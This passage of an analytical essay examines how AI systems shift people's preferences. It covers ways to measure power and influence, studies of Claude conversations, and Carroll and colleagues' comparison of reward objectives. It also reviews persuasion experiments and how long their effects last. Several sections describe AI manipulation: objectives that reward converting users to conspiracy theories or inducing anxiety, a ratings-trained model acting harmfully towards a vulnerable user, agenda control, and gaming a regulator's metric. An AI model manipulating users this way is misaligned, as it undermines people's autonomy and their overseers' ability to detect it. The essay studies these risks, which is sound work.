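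In the library example, the city could ask residents whether they want to hear from the engineer and whether they want an AI system to try to change their opinions. Most would probably want the first but not the second. The analyst would then have a reason to treat the two cities differently without her own theory of legitimate influence.

But meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her approval, and they don't know how easy this would be. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than preferences. A new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change both. Friedman's example suggests that a long enough upbringing can also change both, and people may eventually use AI assistants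 for just as long. *Constructive Alignment* has the same problem, because it uses meta-preferences to limit, among other things, how far a system may set short-term wants against longer-term values.

Consent can fail even if meta-preferences stay the same. Suppose residents of the fully responsive city will accept any campaign that moves them by no more than 20 units, and the city asks for their consent again each period. The persuasion system lowers what they want by 20 units in the first period, 16 in the second and less in each later one. They agree every time and end up wanting 10.7. The city would need to limit the total change as well as the change in each period.

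### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* is the first large-scale attempt to study such influence in everyday AI use. Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a value judgement inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values, meaning deep guiding principles rather than passing preferences. For example, someone who understands that a forest is ecologically important may agree that economic needs should come first because a conversation with an AI assistant pressured her without her noticing. The researchers treat false beliefs, and actions that don't express a person's values, as separate problems.

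This definition compares a person's judgement with their values. It could therefore miss the influence of an assistant that slowly changed those values, because the person's new judgements would fit their new values.

Researchers can rarely identify someone's authentic values from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for distortion instead of proven harm. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who could harm a patient by controlling both the treatment and much of what the patient understands about it, though whether harm follows depends on what the doctor does. For value judgements, they looked at how far users handed moral questions to Claude. Occasionally asking for its opinion counted as mild, and saying that they trusted only its ethical guidance counted as severe. Another Claude model did the rating. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of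 a human's, but that is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for inauthentic value judgements and for inauthentic actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In the conversations flagged for value judgements, users nearly always asked for the moral verdict themselves and seldom disputed it, so most of them would presumably have passed a consent check.

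The researchers found no clear case of an inauthentic value judgement in this sample, but they stress that this doesn't show there were none. Their method relied on users recognising the harm within the same conversation. Many people who regret following advice never go back to tell the chatbot, and someone whose values had really shifted might never feel regret.

Sharma and colleagues found the favourable ratings for such conversations in a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Approval was above average for all three kinds of potential, and also where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The low ratings where users appeared to have made inauthentic judgements or acted against their values partly result from the method, which often identified those cases by expressions of regret.

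These ratings are a problem for the view that a preference is a person's own because she endorses how she came by it. People may endorse an influence because it has already changed their views, as the users who took on false beliefs seem to have done. The ratings are weaker evidence against Christman's test, since the users gave them without first being shown how their views arose. Some flagged conversations may also have contained good advice that users were right to value, and the researchers acknowledge that people may have a lasting wish to defer.

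For future work, they recommend interviewing users and analyzing many conversations with the same person. A researcher who did both could show someone the exchanges in which she came to a view and ask whether she still holds it.

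## The view that power should be measured over everything people might want

To decide whether a preference is really a person's own, an analyst needs to know a lot about her history. Supporters of the fifth view avoid this by asking whether she could get each thing she might want, instead of relying on the preferences she happens to have. Residents who want 10.7 units of library spending and get 10.7 have a lot of power on this view if they could also have had 50 or 100, and very little if 10.7 was the only amount available.

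### The contented slave

If freedom means getting what one wants, a slave can become free by wanting less. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1969) thought this showed that the definition was flawed. He compared giving up a desire one can't satisfy to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off. He also imagined a tyrant who conditions his subjects to want the life he has designed for them. The subjects might feel free, but Berlin didn't think the tyrant had liberated them. The fully responsive city is a milder case of this, since its administration never refuses residents anything.

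Berlin concluded that freedom depends on which doors are open, including those a person doesn't want to go through. In *The instability of freedom as noninterference* (2011), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that freedom also requires that nobody have the power to close them. Suppose a mayor can shut the library whenever she likes, but leaves it open as long as residents flatter her. If open doors were enough, residents could make themselves free by flattering her. Pettit finds this as absurd as a slave becoming free by wanting less, because the mayor has as much power over the residents as before.

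Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have defended the simpler view against arguments of this kind. They say that a slave whose master leaves him alone is still unfree if the master would interfere as soon as the slave stopped being subservient. Similarly, the mayor's residents can have a library while flattering her, but not while criticising her. Counting combinations of options would therefore capture part of what worries Pettit. This works less well for a mayor who could shut the library on a whim but almost certainly won't.

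Amartya Sen similarly argues that we should judge people's well-being by their capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but the person fasting could have eaten. Sen also distrusts satisfaction as a measure because deprived people often adjust their desires to their circumstances. Two residents might never visit the library, one because she prefers television and the other because no bus goes there. A survey of library use would show no difference between them, and a survey of satisfaction might not either if the second had stopped minding.

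Sen does not count every option equally, because he is concerned with lives that people have reason to value. Researchers who want an AI system to calculate people's power have mostly tried to avoid judging which lives those are.

### Counting the goals a person could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that an AI system could use as its objective. They avoid inferring people's actual goals because those goals change and observers can't identify them from behaviour. A resident who never borrows a book may dislike reading, or she may have two jobs. The AI system instead considers a long list of possible goals and estimates, for each one, how likely the person would be to reach it if she had it:

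power = log₂ (*V*₁^*ζ* + *V*₂^*ζ* + … + *V*ₙ^*ζ*)

Here *V*₁ is her probability of reaching the first goal if she pursues it, *V*₂ is the same for the second, and so on. These probabilities allow for her habits and mistakes, and for what other people and the AI system will do. The exponent *ζ* is greater than 1, so goals she can reach reliably count for more. Heitzig and Potham suggest *ζ* = 2. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, where one bit is a free choice between two outcomes she is certain to reach if she pursues them.

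Suppose a city will build a library, a park, a pool or a clinic, and a resident might want any of them. With *ζ* = 2, her power is:

| What the resident can do | Her chance of getting each building if she wants it | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose any of the four | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Choose the library or the park | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Choose between two coin tosses, one for library or park and one for pool or clinic | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 |
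| Nothing, because the city will build a library | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nothing, because the city will draw lots | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼ | −2 |

The third resident has some influence and the fourth has none, but they get the same score. This happens because *ζ* = 2 penalises uncertainty as well as lack of control. With *ζ* = 1, the third resident would score one bit and the last two would both score zero, which seems better for measuring influence. Heitzig and Potham chose a higher value because they want AI systems to make the world more predictable for people. That is a sensible aim for an AI system, but an analyst who only wants to measure influence has less reason to use the higher value.

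One test of the measure used a small simulated world in which a locked door stood between a person and her goal. An AI-controlled robot didn't know her goal and was rewarded only for increasing her power. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI system can help someone without guessing what she wants, at least where one obstacle blocks most of the things she might want.

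### What the August 2026 version changes

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose parts of the formula for convenience. The August 2026 version of *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives most of it from conditions that a measure of power should meet. For example, adding a goal that a person cannot reach should leave her power unchanged, and her power over two unrelated matters should add up. A resident who can choose among four buildings and separately between two bus routes has eight combinations, or three bits, two for the building and one for the route. Together, the conditions require a logarithm and an exponent greater than 1, but setting the exponent to 2 is still a choice.

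The 2026 version also allows goals on the list to overlap. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham recommended a list on which every possible course of events fulfils exactly one goal, but the new version requires only that every possible state of the world fulfils at least one. The measure can therefore count what Brian Barry called luck as power. If the list consists of "the city has a library" and "the city has a park", a resident of a city with both scores one bit even if she had no say over either.

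A further change affects how the measure combines different people's power. In both versions, the total for a population is based on this formula:

total = −log₂ (2^(−*ξW*₁) + 2^(−*ξW*₂) + …)

*W*₁ is the first person's power, *W*₂ is the second's, and a higher *ξ* gives more protection to whoever has the least power. The 2025 paper set *ξ* at 1, so that no gain in one other person's power could make up for taking away someone's last choice between two options. The 2026 version shows that if everyone starts with one bit, this protection holds against gains to *k* other people for *k* up to 2^*ξ* − 1. That is one other person when *ξ* = 1, and covering a million other residents of a city would require a *ξ* of about 20.

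### Counting who can settle a decision

Moon and Boudreaux count the people and AI systems in the coalitions that can settle a decision, rather than the goals that people can reach. In a council of five that decides by majority, any three members who agree will get their way, and there are ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of those ten groups is entirely human. If they take a third seat, the AI systems can settle every decision by themselves, and the two remaining humans need the vote of at least one AI system to settle any.

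In the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An analyst would still need to check who belongs to it, because a human council that requires unanimity also has only one such coalition, the whole council.

The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose an AI system runs a city alone and builds whatever residents ask for. Residents have a lot of power by Heitzig and Potham's formula, because they can reach many goals, but they don't belong to any coalition that can settle a decision. Now suppose humans hold every seat on a council that has no money. They control every coalition but can reach few goals. Pettit would side with Moon and Boudreaux about the city, because its residents depend on the AI system's continued goodwill.

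Moon and Boudreaux draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A decisive coalition gets its way on whatever its members agree about, so an analyst doesn't need to know what they want. This definition allows preferences to differ from case to case but takes them as given in each decision. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI can reduce human agency: humans lose roles in decisions, AI systems gain such roles, or AI systems control the agenda. None of these is a change in what people want, so the metrics miss persuasion that doesn't change the voting rules.

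Agenda control comes closest to changing preferences. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people wouldn't know about the options an AI system had left out. They can hardly complain about the omission, so an analyst has to compare the options they receive with a wider list from another source.

Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. A low override rate might mean that people have stopped thinking for themselves, or that the recommendations are good.

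### Options that people can't or don't use

A person may have options that she doesn't understand. Heitzig and Potham's formula allows for this because it uses her actual chance of reaching a goal, including the chance of a mistake. Suppose a resident filling in a form is ten times as likely to pick the option she intends as each of the others. With two options, she gets the right one 91% of the time, and her power is 0.72 bits. With nine, she gets it 56% of the time, and her power rises to 1.47 bits. With forty, she gets it only 20% of the time, and her power falls back to 0.74 bits. A city that keeps adding options to a form may therefore leave residents with no more power than they had at the start.

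The formula can also allow for ignorance. A resident who wanted a mobile library but didn't know that the state would pay for one would probably fail to get it, so her measured power would be lower if the model of her behaviour included this ignorance. The model can also include her reactions to what the AI system has done before, so a system that misled her about how to apply for funding could lower her measured power.

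A goal that someone has led her never to consider is harder to account for. The formula measures whether she would get a mobile library if she already wanted one. If she would know how to apply, the mobile library counts as within her reach, even though she may never think of wanting it.

An experiment suggests how much this could matter. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experts in estimating cause and effect to analyse a dataset with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At four points, participants had to choose between two defensible methods, and the agent made the best honest case for one of them, picked by coin flip. Participants chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. If they had already taken a side, they were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other method.

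Both methods were available throughout, so counting reachable goals would give each participant one bit of power over each decision. Yet the coin flip settled most of the choices. More than half of the participants rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer explaining their choices.

Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. Both methods were defensible, so participants had little reason to resist. They might have resisted more over something they cared about. They were also judging evidence, and people's wishes for their city may be harder to change. Still, the experiment shows that people can have a real choice while something else largely determines what they choose.

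### Whether an imagined preference lasts

The first two views differ on whether a hypothetical preference should be held fixed or exposed to influence. Considering every possible preference does not settle this, because the analyst still has to decide whether to hold each one fixed.

Heitzig and Potham hold each imagined goal fixed when they calculate a person's chance of reaching it. Elsewhere in the 2025 paper, they do allow goals to change, and the AI system plans on the assumption that people might adopt new, randomly drawn goals at any time. But these changes don't depend on what the AI system has told people, so the calculation doesn't include persuasion.

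The difference is large in the fully responsive city. Library spending at period ten can be divided into ten bands, from 0–10 up to 90–100, with each band a possible goal for the residents as a group. If the residents keep their initial goal, they can reach any of the ten, which gives them log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. If they start out wanting the middle of a band and are then exposed to the persuasion system for ten periods, the amount they want falls to about a tenth. Residents who first wanted 55 units get 5.9, and those who first wanted 95 get 10.2. Only those who started in the lowest band get spending in the band they first wanted, so by this count the residents can reach one goal out of ten, which gives them log₂ 1, or zero bits.

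The half-responsive city has the same problem. Its sustained response is 0.5 and its one-off response is 0.014, whatever preference residents start with. If residents might want anything from 0 to 200 units, spending at period ten can range from 0 to 100 if they hold their preference throughout, and from 0 to 2.8 if they only start with it.

Supporters of the view can defend holding goals fixed by saying that power is what people could get if they persisted, and that giving up is different from being refused. This is much the same defence as the one for a sustained change, and it has the same drawback, because the analyst still needs a second measure of who produced people's preferences. If supporters instead let influence change the imagined goals, they again can't tell the honest engineer from the persuasion system.

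The view solves one problem that a fixed measure had. If an administration ignores the first 20 units residents ask for and spends half of anything above that, its response depends on how much they currently want, so a persuasion campaign can change the result even if the administration's rule stays the same. If the analyst weights all levels from 0 to 100 equally, the average response is 0.4 before and after the campaign. But the average depends on the weight given to each possible preference, so a persuasion system could still change it if the weights followed residents' current wishes.

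Pettit's condition suggests another way to account for persuasion. Suppose the administration of the fully responsive city owns a persuasion system but has never switched it on. If residents change their minds now, spending in ten periods' time will still fully reflect the change, so their one-off response is 1. An analyst who followed Pettit would also report the response with the system switched on, which is 0.107. Residents could raise this second figure by winning a binding ban on the system, even if the administration had never intended to use it.

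## What each choice of preferences would make an AI system do

Analysts can use the five views to choose which preferences to measure influence against, and developers must similarly choose which preferences an AI system should serve. Suppose Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse if she ever requests unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. The assistant could follow her earlier preference or her current one. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could also soothe her worries about her health until she enjoys burgers without guilt.

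Alice's case comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which compares eight objectives by working out what a system that pursued each one perfectly would do in the same few cases. Three of the researchers also worked on the 2022 recommender simulations.

### A decision process with changing preferences

AI researchers often model a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system chooses an action, and the action affects which state comes next. A fixed reward function scores every step, and the system looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

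Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their model a person has a cognitive state *θ*, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she judges the system's actions. The probabilities of the next state of the world and the next state of the person both depend on what the system does:

P(next *s*, next *θ* | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

Here *s* is the state of the world and *a* is the system's action. Each cognitive state *θ* has its own reward function, which scores every possible step, including those that would happen while the person was in a different cognitive state. For example, a teetotaller can have a preference about whether anyone should pour her a drink if she ever takes up drinking.

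Sometimes no single policy is best under every reward function a person could come to have. The model then doesn't determine what the system should do until somebody chooses which of those reward functions to use.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with inaction, a policy of doing nothing at every step. A policy *π* influences a person if:

P(path of *θ* | *π*) ≠ P(path of *θ* | inaction)

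An objective gives a system an incentive to influence someone if every optimal policy under that objective influences them. This definition covers accidental as well as planned influence. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, focused mainly on whether a system gains by changing people.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step an AI system can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. He scores the two actions as follows:

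| | The system does nothing | The system shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Its horizon, *H*, is the number of steps over which it adds up the scores. Doing nothing scores 10*H*. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 the first time, because he still dislikes them, and 100 each time after that, for a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1). With a horizon of two steps, doing nothing scores higher, by 20 to 0. With three, converting Bob scores higher, by 100 to 30, and with ten the gap grows to 800 to 100.

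This is circular responsiveness again, since from the second step on the system gives Bob exactly what he wants. Having Bob set his original score low enough to prevent conversion, on the grounds that it is so bad for him, would not solve the problem. If Bob may lower his score to stop the system, the conspiracy theorist may raise his to encourage it, and Carroll and colleagues point out that neither would ever have a reason to stop.

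Adding up scores from different versions of a person can override a preference that all of them share. In another of their examples, someone scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the system influences her, and at 25 and 20 afterward. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, but influencing her at every step except the last earns 185, because she scores both options 20 points higher after the change.

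### The reluctant poet

Optimizing for a person's initial preferences looks safer, because the system then has no incentive to make him easier to please. It would leave Bob alone if he started in his natural state. But if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind, which is a form of lock-in.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also lead a system to change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it doesn't make him happy. He isn't doing anything about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. A system that serves his initial ambition encourages him to start writing poetry and then to carry on, even though once he becomes a poet he hates it, no longer wants to be one, and scores every step of his new life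 at −10.

Some people would say that Derek's assistant did the right thing, since Derek had accepted that poetry might make him unhappy. It is harder to say the same of Charlie's AI system. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, and the system can raise his aim only by making him anxious about dehydration. To get him to drink two units, it has to make him anxious enough to aim for three. The result scores 0 under his original preferences, up from −1, but −5 under his new, anxious ones.

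### The eight objectives compared

The table gives the best policy under each objective for Bob (who starts in his natural state), Derek, and a news feed. The feed can show ordinary news or clickbait, which users like at the time but makes them trust the feed less.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Bob | Derek | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person's preferences at that step | Converts him if the horizon is three steps or more | Leaves him alone | Shows news, then clickbait at the last step |
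| Final reward | Every step by his final preferences | Converts him | Encourages him until the last step, then stops | Shows news |
| Initial reward | Every step by his initial preferences | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the preferences he would have had under inaction | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but only for policies that don't influence him | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |
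| Myopic reward | Only the next step, by his current preferences | Leaves him alone | Encourages him | Shows clickbait until users lose trust, then news |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one set of preferences that the developer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Only allows policies that every version of him likes at least as much as inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news |

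Real-time reward protects Derek but not Bob, and initial reward does the reverse. Natural shifts reward uses a pre-influence baseline, but the system would still encourage Derek, because without it he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Under final reward, the system stops encouraging Derek at the last moment so that he ends up judging his time as a poet by his old ambition.

Privileged reward is the closest to the view that preferences should be judged by how they were formed. It works if the developer chooses the right preferences to privilege, such as those Bob has in his natural state, but it provides no way to identify them.

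Several of these objectives resemble current training methods, although Carroll and colleagues say the matches rest on simplifying assumptions. Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning to maximise total engagement. This is close to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot developers often train on ratings that people give after reading an answer. This resembles final reward, because the answer can flatter or mislead people before they rate it. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes further training a safety-trained model to win a thumbs-up from users. The model's ratings rose, but in rare cases it behaved harmfully towards particular users, including one whose stored profile mentioned a meth addiction.

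### Long and short horizons

Under real-time reward, the system converts Bob only if it looks at least three steps ahead, so a developer might hope to prevent harmful influence by keeping the horizon short. Carroll and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, every policy that is best by real-time reward will change the person's preferences if the horizon is long enough. Their theorem covers settings with no randomness and finitely many states, in which a person can move from one set of preferences to another but never back. It also requires that the system can earn a higher average reward per step after the change, judged by the new preferences, than it could ever earn without the change, judged by the old ones.

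This is because the system loses from the change once and gains from it at every later step. The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case, because he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar. If his first score for the conspiracy theories were −10,000 instead of −100, a system with a horizon of 113 steps or more would still convert him. A stronger initial objection means the system needs a longer horizon to gain from influencing him, but it would still gain if the horizon were long enough.

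Very short horizons have a different weakness. In the news feed example, a system that considers only the next step shows clickbait because the loss of trust comes later, whereas one that plans further ahead shows news. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a recommender with a longer horizon might also learn to make users addicted, which takes many steps. The incentive to influence people can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one example that Carroll and colleagues constructed, influence is the system's best strategy only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

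It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. A recommender might choose one video at a time by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on data from its latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually choose the same videos as a system that plans the whole session.

### Acting only when every version agrees

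ParetoUD, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability, is the strictest of the eight. It allows a policy only if:

*EU*_*θ*(*π*) ≥ *EU*_*θ*(inaction) for every *θ* the person could reach

Here *EU*_*θ* is the expected total score by the preferences in *θ*. If several policies pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. The rule extends the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's test for nudges, that people should agree both before and after a nudge that it is good for them. The rule never adds one version's scores to another's, so a policy can't pass by moving someone into a state where they score everything more highly.

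The rule does allow some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system encouraged, but both before and after being persuaded, Taylor would prefer either career to remaining undecided. The rule therefore allows the system to encourage either career.

For Bob, the rule allows only inaction. Each time the system shows him conspiracy theories, Bob with his natural preferences scores the result 110 lower than if it had done nothing, so he vetoes it. Bob as a conspiracy theorist would score ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but he can't veto it because the rule compares inaction with itself, so it always passes.

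Every version of the person that the system could produce has a veto, including versions it does not plan to produce. Suppose an AI tutor could teach a pupil mathematics but could also put her off the subject for life. It could teach her only if the version of her who hates mathematics would also approve. A system that can change people in more ways may therefore be able to do less good, because more versions of each person can veto its actions.

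Inaction also has drawbacks. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. A rule that uses only the scores can't treat the two cases differently, just as it can't treat teaching and persuasion differently in the library model, so ParetoUD doesn't nudge Diana.

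The strictest rule, ParetoUD, does not always protect people either. All the versions of Charlie think that one unit of water is too little, so they all prefer that the system frighten him rather than do nothing, and ParetoUD allows it. But the anxiety makes his life worse by the preferences he has while he is living it.

*Constructive Alignment* objects that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. The paper's own cap on influence works better for preferences that change by degrees, such as those about library spending, than for Bob's case, since he either is a conspiracy theorist or isn't. Carroll and colleagues think that moral judgements about influence are hard to avoid, and that if users wouldn't unambiguously welcome anything a system could do, its developers should consider whether to build it at all.

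### A target and a measure

These results concern targets, the quantities an AI system should maximise. A poor target can still be a useful measure, because a measure only has to describe what happened. Goodhart's law is the usual statement of this, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A measure can track a goal well under ordinary conditions but badly under extreme ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that a correlation between the two doesn't show that the policy which maximises the measure also maximises the goal. Cities with satisfied residents may usually have good libraries, but a system told to maximise satisfaction could talk residents out of wanting libraries.

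*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies what happens to a goal as the measure of it keeps rising. In the best case the goal rises too, and in the worst case it falls. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, the outcome depends on how common extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. If they are common enough, pursuing the measure becomes useless and eventually harmful.

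Derek's unhappiness is therefore an argument against telling a system to maximise his initial preferences, but not against measuring by them. The system had to choose whether to encourage him, whereas an analyst who used his initial preferences could report other findings too. She could correctly report that he got the life he first wanted, that he now scores it at −10 a step, and that he would not have changed if the system had done nothing.

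The excessive caution of ParetoUD also matters less for a measure, because an analyst could count how many versions of a person prefer what the system did to inaction, instead of requiring all of them to. The count would be one out of two for Bob if the system converts him, and three out of three for Taylor. But it depends on which versions the analyst includes. If the system could have turned Bob into any of nine kinds of conspiracy theorist, all glad of the change, nine of his ten versions would approve.

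The theorem on long horizons shows when a system would gain by changing people, but it also doesn't measure how far any real system has changed them. Auditors could still use it to choose which systems to check first, such as those that learn from users' current reactions and plan far ahead.

The definition of influence still applies. It compares the probabilities of all the paths a person's preferences might take, so it avoids the weakness of the formula in *Constructive Alignment*, which compares only averages. But it shows only whether there was influence, and an analyst who wants to know how much has to add a measure of distance. She also has to decide what counts as inaction. For the news feed, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

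A city that averages its residents' satisfaction over ten years also faces the problem of adding up scores from different versions of a person. Responsiveness avoids this problem if the analyst measures it in units of spending, which mean the same before and after residents change their minds.

Better data would not settle which preferences to use. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the designer knows every version of a person and how each action moves her between them, and they still found no objective that avoided both unwanted influence and excessive caution. An analyst with equally complete data could not distinguish Bob's case from Diana's by the numbers alone.

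A measure can also become a target once researchers publish it. Suppose a regulator fined companies according to how far their assistants moved people from the path they would have followed if the assistants had done nothing. A company could avoid the fine by having its assistant withhold the engineer's report on the library buildings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends validating a measure under the pressures it will face in use, so a regulator would need to test this one on companies that stood to gain from a good score.

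## How much AI systems change what people want, and for how long

The choice among the five views would hardly matter if AI systems had little effect on what people want, or if the effect wore off within days. In the fully responsive city, for example, the sustained and one-off responses would be the same without the persuasion system. So how much the views differ in practice depends on how much AI systems change what people want and how much of that change lasts.

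### What one conversation does

Most experiments test a single conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the largest set, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for nine minutes on average with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved by 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when it was told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average.

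Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers moved people by 6.9 points, and the AI systems moved them by 5.9 points more. The advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems say. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

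Chatbots also changed opinions more than political advertising did in an experiment (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). A conversation with a chatbot raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The videos lasted a minute at most and a typical conversation lasted seven turns, so part of the difference may come from the extra time people spent on the subject. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show how many people still held the new view a week later.

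### What remains months later

In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained after one month.

The debater and canvasser experiments had a much longer follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these people, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining AI effect is statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the human one is not. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, so a result this close to zero warrants some caution.

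The two follow-ups suggest that persuasion doesn't fade at a constant rate. If people lost 60% of the remaining effect every month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but the actual figure was about 14%. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and issues, but most of the effect seems to disappear quickly while a small part lasts much longer.

Effects on behaviour may not last even that long. In another of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised donations by 21 pence and one with a canvasser by about 7 pence. When the same people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

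One small study did find shifts that lasted without fading, though only over two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. When someone had judged an act harshly, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0. When they had judged it mildly, the chatbot argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4.

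The design makes this result hard to interpret. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Ratings in the control condition started near the middle of the scale, so this tendency wouldn't show up there. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this explanation, but only 26 people contributed to the test of stricter judgements, and the finding needs a larger replication.

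### Why small remainders matter over years

The library model shows why AI persuasion could still matter in the long run, even with a remainder of only 1.9 points.

Suppose each period in the fully responsive city is a month, and the persuasion system still moves residents a fifth of the way towards zero each time. But residents now also drift back towards their old view, so 60% of any shift wears off by the following month. They settle at 75 units instead of falling towards zero. If the city switches the system off, they are back to wanting 98 units within three months.

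Now suppose that 15% of each month's push never wears off and the rest fades slightly faster, so that 40% of a single push remains after a month. A researcher who followed people for one month after one push would get the same result in both cases. But in the second case, residents want 59 units after a year and 4 after ten years. They don't recover when the system stops, because nearly all the shift has become permanent.

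We can't tell from the existing follow-ups which case is closer to reality. The confidence interval for the remaining AI effect runs from about 3% to 26% of the original effect, and nobody knows whether an effect that lasted ten months would last ten years.

The effects of real conversations may also not add up the way the model's monthly pushes do. The first conversation might persuade everyone who is open to the argument, so later ones would change little. People may also hear the opposing case from friends or another AI system. But repetition can protect a view. In Druckman's month-long experiment, participants who heard the same argument again rejected the opposing one. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations with the same participants in four weekly sessions, lets researchers study repetition, but only over a short period.

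Daily use differs from these experiments in other ways too. Participants were paid to spend 15 minutes discussing one political issue with a system instructed to change their minds. Few people would choose to do that, and most assistants have no such instructions. But someone who consults an assistant every day may get its views on hundreds of subjects, including many on which she has no firm opinion and hears no other view. A single-conversation experiment could therefore overstate the effect of an ordinary conversation but understate the effect of ten years of them.

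### Four weeks of daily conversations

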